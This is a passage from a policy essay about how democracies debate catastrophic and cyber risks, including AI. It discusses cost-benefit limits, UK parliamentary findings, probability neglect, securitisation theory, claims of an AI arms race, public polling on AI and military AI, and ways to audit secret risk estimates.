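Some choices remain open even with good estimates. Rose-Ackerman argues in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom* that no analysis of large, irreversible and uncertain disasters can produce a single recommendation that "maximizes net benefits". Experts should estimate costs and risks, but politicians have to choose between competing values and should ask the public first.

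For example, one programme might save 50 lives a year by keeping hospital computers running. Another, at the same price, might lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points. The second saves 100 lives a year on average, but it makes no difference in 9,999 years out of 10,000, so reasonable people could prefer either.

Rose-Ackerman adds that cost-benefit analysis treats all costs equally, whoever pays them. If protecting the water supply costs £300 million a year, 30 million households could each pay £10 through their water bills. If the money came from income tax instead, a pensioner with a very low income would pay nothing and a banker would pay much more. The net benefit is the same either way, so we cannot use it to decide who should pay.

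Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, similarly call for democratic deliberation on how much harm from AI a society should accept. They complain that AI companies and safety organisations have proposed their own limits, which a supposed arms race has skewed. An engineer can estimate that a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, but has no special authority to decide whether that chance is acceptable.

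Publicity can also change what governments and companies agree in private. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own military agreement within hours. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive was amending the terms by 2 March because of the criticism, according to the security writer Jackie Singh in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026). The critics included hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees.

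### "Complacent" ministers and a "national reckoning"

In *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that the British government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks. It said the public lacks a full picture of hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran, including cyber attacks, and that ministers should stop being "squeamish" about describing them. The committee expects people to respond to honesty with trust rather than alarm. It also wants the prime minister to make a yearly statement on resilience to Parliament, which would guarantee some debate even in a quiet year.

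Coussins, who chairs the committee, cited the first British survey of how the public sees risk. Most adults expected emergencies to become more common over the next decade, but felt only slightly prepared and informed, or not at all. They may need practical instructions more than further warnings.

Ministers' language has since become more urgent. On 9 December the Cabinet Office announced the National Cyber Action Plan with Jarvis's phrase "national reckoning". Yet the government had first planned to publish it by the end of 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported that repeated delays to cyber policy had made it look like a low political priority. Closer scrutiny might have made it harder for Rishi Sunak's government to describe the country's cyber laws as "updated" when it had not introduced the bill to update them.

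A strong warning can still leave the public poorly informed. *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, also warned that public bodies and firms were not ready for one. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024. If those count as serious, serious breaches were already happening. If Narayan meant something much worse, the public needs to know what it is and over what period he expects it.

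The committee's figures have similar problems. It reported over 90,000 attempted cyber attacks a year on Britain's defence system, a number that is less alarming given that one large company in the government's business survey blocks more than 52,000 phishing attempts a year. The committee also wrote that recovering from cyber attacks costs £14.7 billion a year, without mentioning that KPMG called this estimate indicative and possibly too high.

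### How fear can distort debate

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a reason for caution in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome is frightening, people tend to react to how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein cited an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which people typically said they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

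The same reaction could lead to bad budgets. In the invented country, monitoring was worth buying only if the yearly chance of a £90 billion disaster was above about 0.7%, or roughly once in 140 years. Voters who had just seen a film about hospitals losing power might support it just as strongly if the chance were 0.01%. However, the experiment was about personal payments, and a long debate in which opponents challenge each other's estimates might reduce the effect. Ministers can help by giving the probability along with the scenario.

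Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a different danger in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory of securitisation, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and asks for measures outside normal politics. If the audience accepts this, the government can use secrecy or emergency powers that people would otherwise reject. If not, the speaker has only attempted to securitise the issue. The theory applies to both real and invented threats, and they generally preferred to deal with issues through ordinary politics.

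By this standard, the British debate is still open, despite the phrase "national reckoning". The action plan relies mostly on voluntary measures, and Parliament is still debating the cyber bill. The American memorandum on military AI comes closer to closing debate, because it directs officials to remove obstacles as if the country were at war. A country can therefore hear many speeches about national survival while barely discussing the alternatives.

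### Who supplies the figures

Some of the people who describe the danger also sell protection against it. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) argued that American warnings of "cyber doom" lacked evidence the public could check. Brito and Watkins feared that a "cyber-industrial complex" would supply security to the government and create demand for it. They compared the warnings with claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion and with the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when American officials overestimated the number of Soviet bombers. They wanted any increase in spending to be better justified. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* agreed that the topic deserved debate but rejected their conclusions.

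Fifteen years later, Singh made a similar argument about military AI. Singh objects that the January memorandum assumes there is an AI arms race without defending the claim. In Singh's view, nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from those who profit from them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also reject the idea that America is in a race with China.

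Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited the threat from China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. None of this proves that lobbying caused the increase or that the threat was false.

British and Japanese authorities reported that attacks rose in 2026, which is the strongest reply to critics who think warnings about cyberattacks are exaggerated. In 2011 the worst scenarios were largely hypothetical, but the public has since seen an attack stop production at Jaguar Land Rover. Brito and Watkins's complaint about missing evidence is therefore much weaker today, although the available counts still do not measure how much damage AI adds.

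The rise in attacks does not refute Singh's argument, because it does not show which country leads in military AI. But Singh goes too far in claiming that only AI companies can measure progress. AISI and Epoch AI have compared Chinese open-weight models with the best closed American ones. They cannot do the same for secret military systems, which matter most in an arms race.

A source's financial interest is a reason to check its figures, but not to reject them. Software makers that would have to pay for better security also have an interest in understating the danger. ESET sells security software, but it published a breakdown of its £64 billion estimate, so readers could see that the total includes security budgets.

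### Measuring the amount of debate

Parallel Parliament's *Civil Preparedness for War* (2026) reports that in April Lord Bruce of Bennachie asked the government to provide more time for the subject because so many peers were interested. Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026) lists 45 contributions from 28 speakers in a Commons debate on 2 June. These counts don't show whether anyone compared the costs of different measures or changed the government's mind.

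It would be more sensible to give debate time to large decisions that are still open, especially those that depend on values or restrict people's rights, than to divide it in proportion to expected loss. Suppose a parliament sits for 1,200 hours a year and cyber attacks cost the country 0.3% of GDP. A proportional share would give members 3.6 hours for cyber security, too little to examine a complicated bill. If losses doubled, they would get 7.2 hours, even if they had no new decisions to make.

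News coverage is an even rougher measure. An article claiming that AI hacked the NSA would count as much as one correcting the claim. An attack on a famous shop also usually gets more coverage than a serious weakness at an obscure supplier to hospitals, because reporters know about the attack and customers notice it.

### What polls measure

Polls measure what people think about a subject, not how much they discuss it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 44% of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The 2026 poll of the same title, which surveyed 1,397 adults in March, found that 55% did. By September the figure was 53%, according to Quinnipiac.

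Most of that increase came before September 2026, when the NCSC began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, so those attacks cannot explain it. Worry about jobs is a more likely cause. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October also found sharply rising concern about AI's effects on the environment and schools (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

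Other polls on the pace of AI or its military use include Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) and a Fox News survey (2026). The table gives the main results, with quotations where the exact wording matters.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397 adults | "How concerned are you about AI" | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
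| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397 adults | Support or oppose the military using AI to select targets | 51% oppose, 36% support |
| ARI, March | 2,200 adults | Lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment", not be left entirely to AI | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| ARI, March | 2,200 adults | Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill in war? | 57% disagree, 29% agree |
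| Morning Consult, February | 1,976 adults | AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | 75% say this |
| Fox News, March | 1,001 registered voters | Concern about AI | 66% extremely or very concerned |
| Labow, September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

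The two ARI questions show how much wording matters. Only 11% rejected human judgment in decisions to kill, but 29% would sometimes let weapons decide alone. Some people may want human control in general, with a few exceptions. Others may have misread the second question, which was worded for a yes or no but offered degrees of agreement as answers. ARI is an advocacy group, and either side could quote the answer that suited it.

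In the Fox News survey, concern about AI equalled concern about Iran getting a nuclear bomb, but voters may not consider the two equally likely or want to spend the same on each. General questions about AI also don't measure how much people worry about cyber attacks. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The larger group could have been thinking of hackers, weapons or fake videos.

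### What reached voters in the midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Cyber attacks and military AI seem to have played a much smaller part, even though a majority opposed letting AI select targets.

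Data centres gave voters the most direct choice. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found widespread opposition to building more. On 3 November, Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported, voters went against data centres in nearly all the local measures. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. People can see a data centre and worry about its effect on their bills. In the Quinnipiac University Poll in March, 72% of those who opposed one in their community gave electricity costs as a reason.

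The results are weaker evidence about national policy. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Labow reports that 39% of voters trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but an election between two parties that many distrusted on AI gave them little chance to say how.

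### Secrecy, audits and published tests

Voters cannot judge whether a programme deserves more money if its results are secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials were testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. The public learned of the tests only from current and former officials and does not have the results.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary, because publishing a list of weak systems would help attackers. But it also lets ministers release only the evidence that supports their case. Suppose analysts produce ten estimates of a yearly loss, from £1 billion to £10 billion in steps of £1 billion. The average is £5.5 billion. If ministers publish only the three highest, the public sees an average of £9 billion, although every published estimate is genuine.

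Governments may also withhold information that the public could use. Parallel Parliament (2026) records the MP Adrian Ramsay's complaint that ministers released only part of an intelligence assessment, and only after a freedom of information request. The assessment covered the loss of nature as a threat to national security. Secrecy is harder to justify on that subject than on flaws in a power station's software.

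Independent auditors can reveal a lot without exposing particular systems. The National Audit Office reported weak basic controls across 58 critical government systems, which gave Parliament enough information to question ministers without guiding an attacker. AISI publishes how often AI models break into its test networks and which conditions helped them. Military AI needs similar tests. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* warns that even Pentagon decision-makers struggle to know whether the technology works in the real world.

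Auditors with security clearance could also check how accurate secret warnings have been. Suppose an intelligence agency gave each of 40 possible attacks a 25% chance of happening within a year. If those estimates were accurate, about ten attacks should have happened. The agency probably exaggerated the risk if only two did, and underestimated it if 20 did. The auditors could publish these totals without naming any of the attacks, which would give voters a better idea of how seriously to take the next warning.
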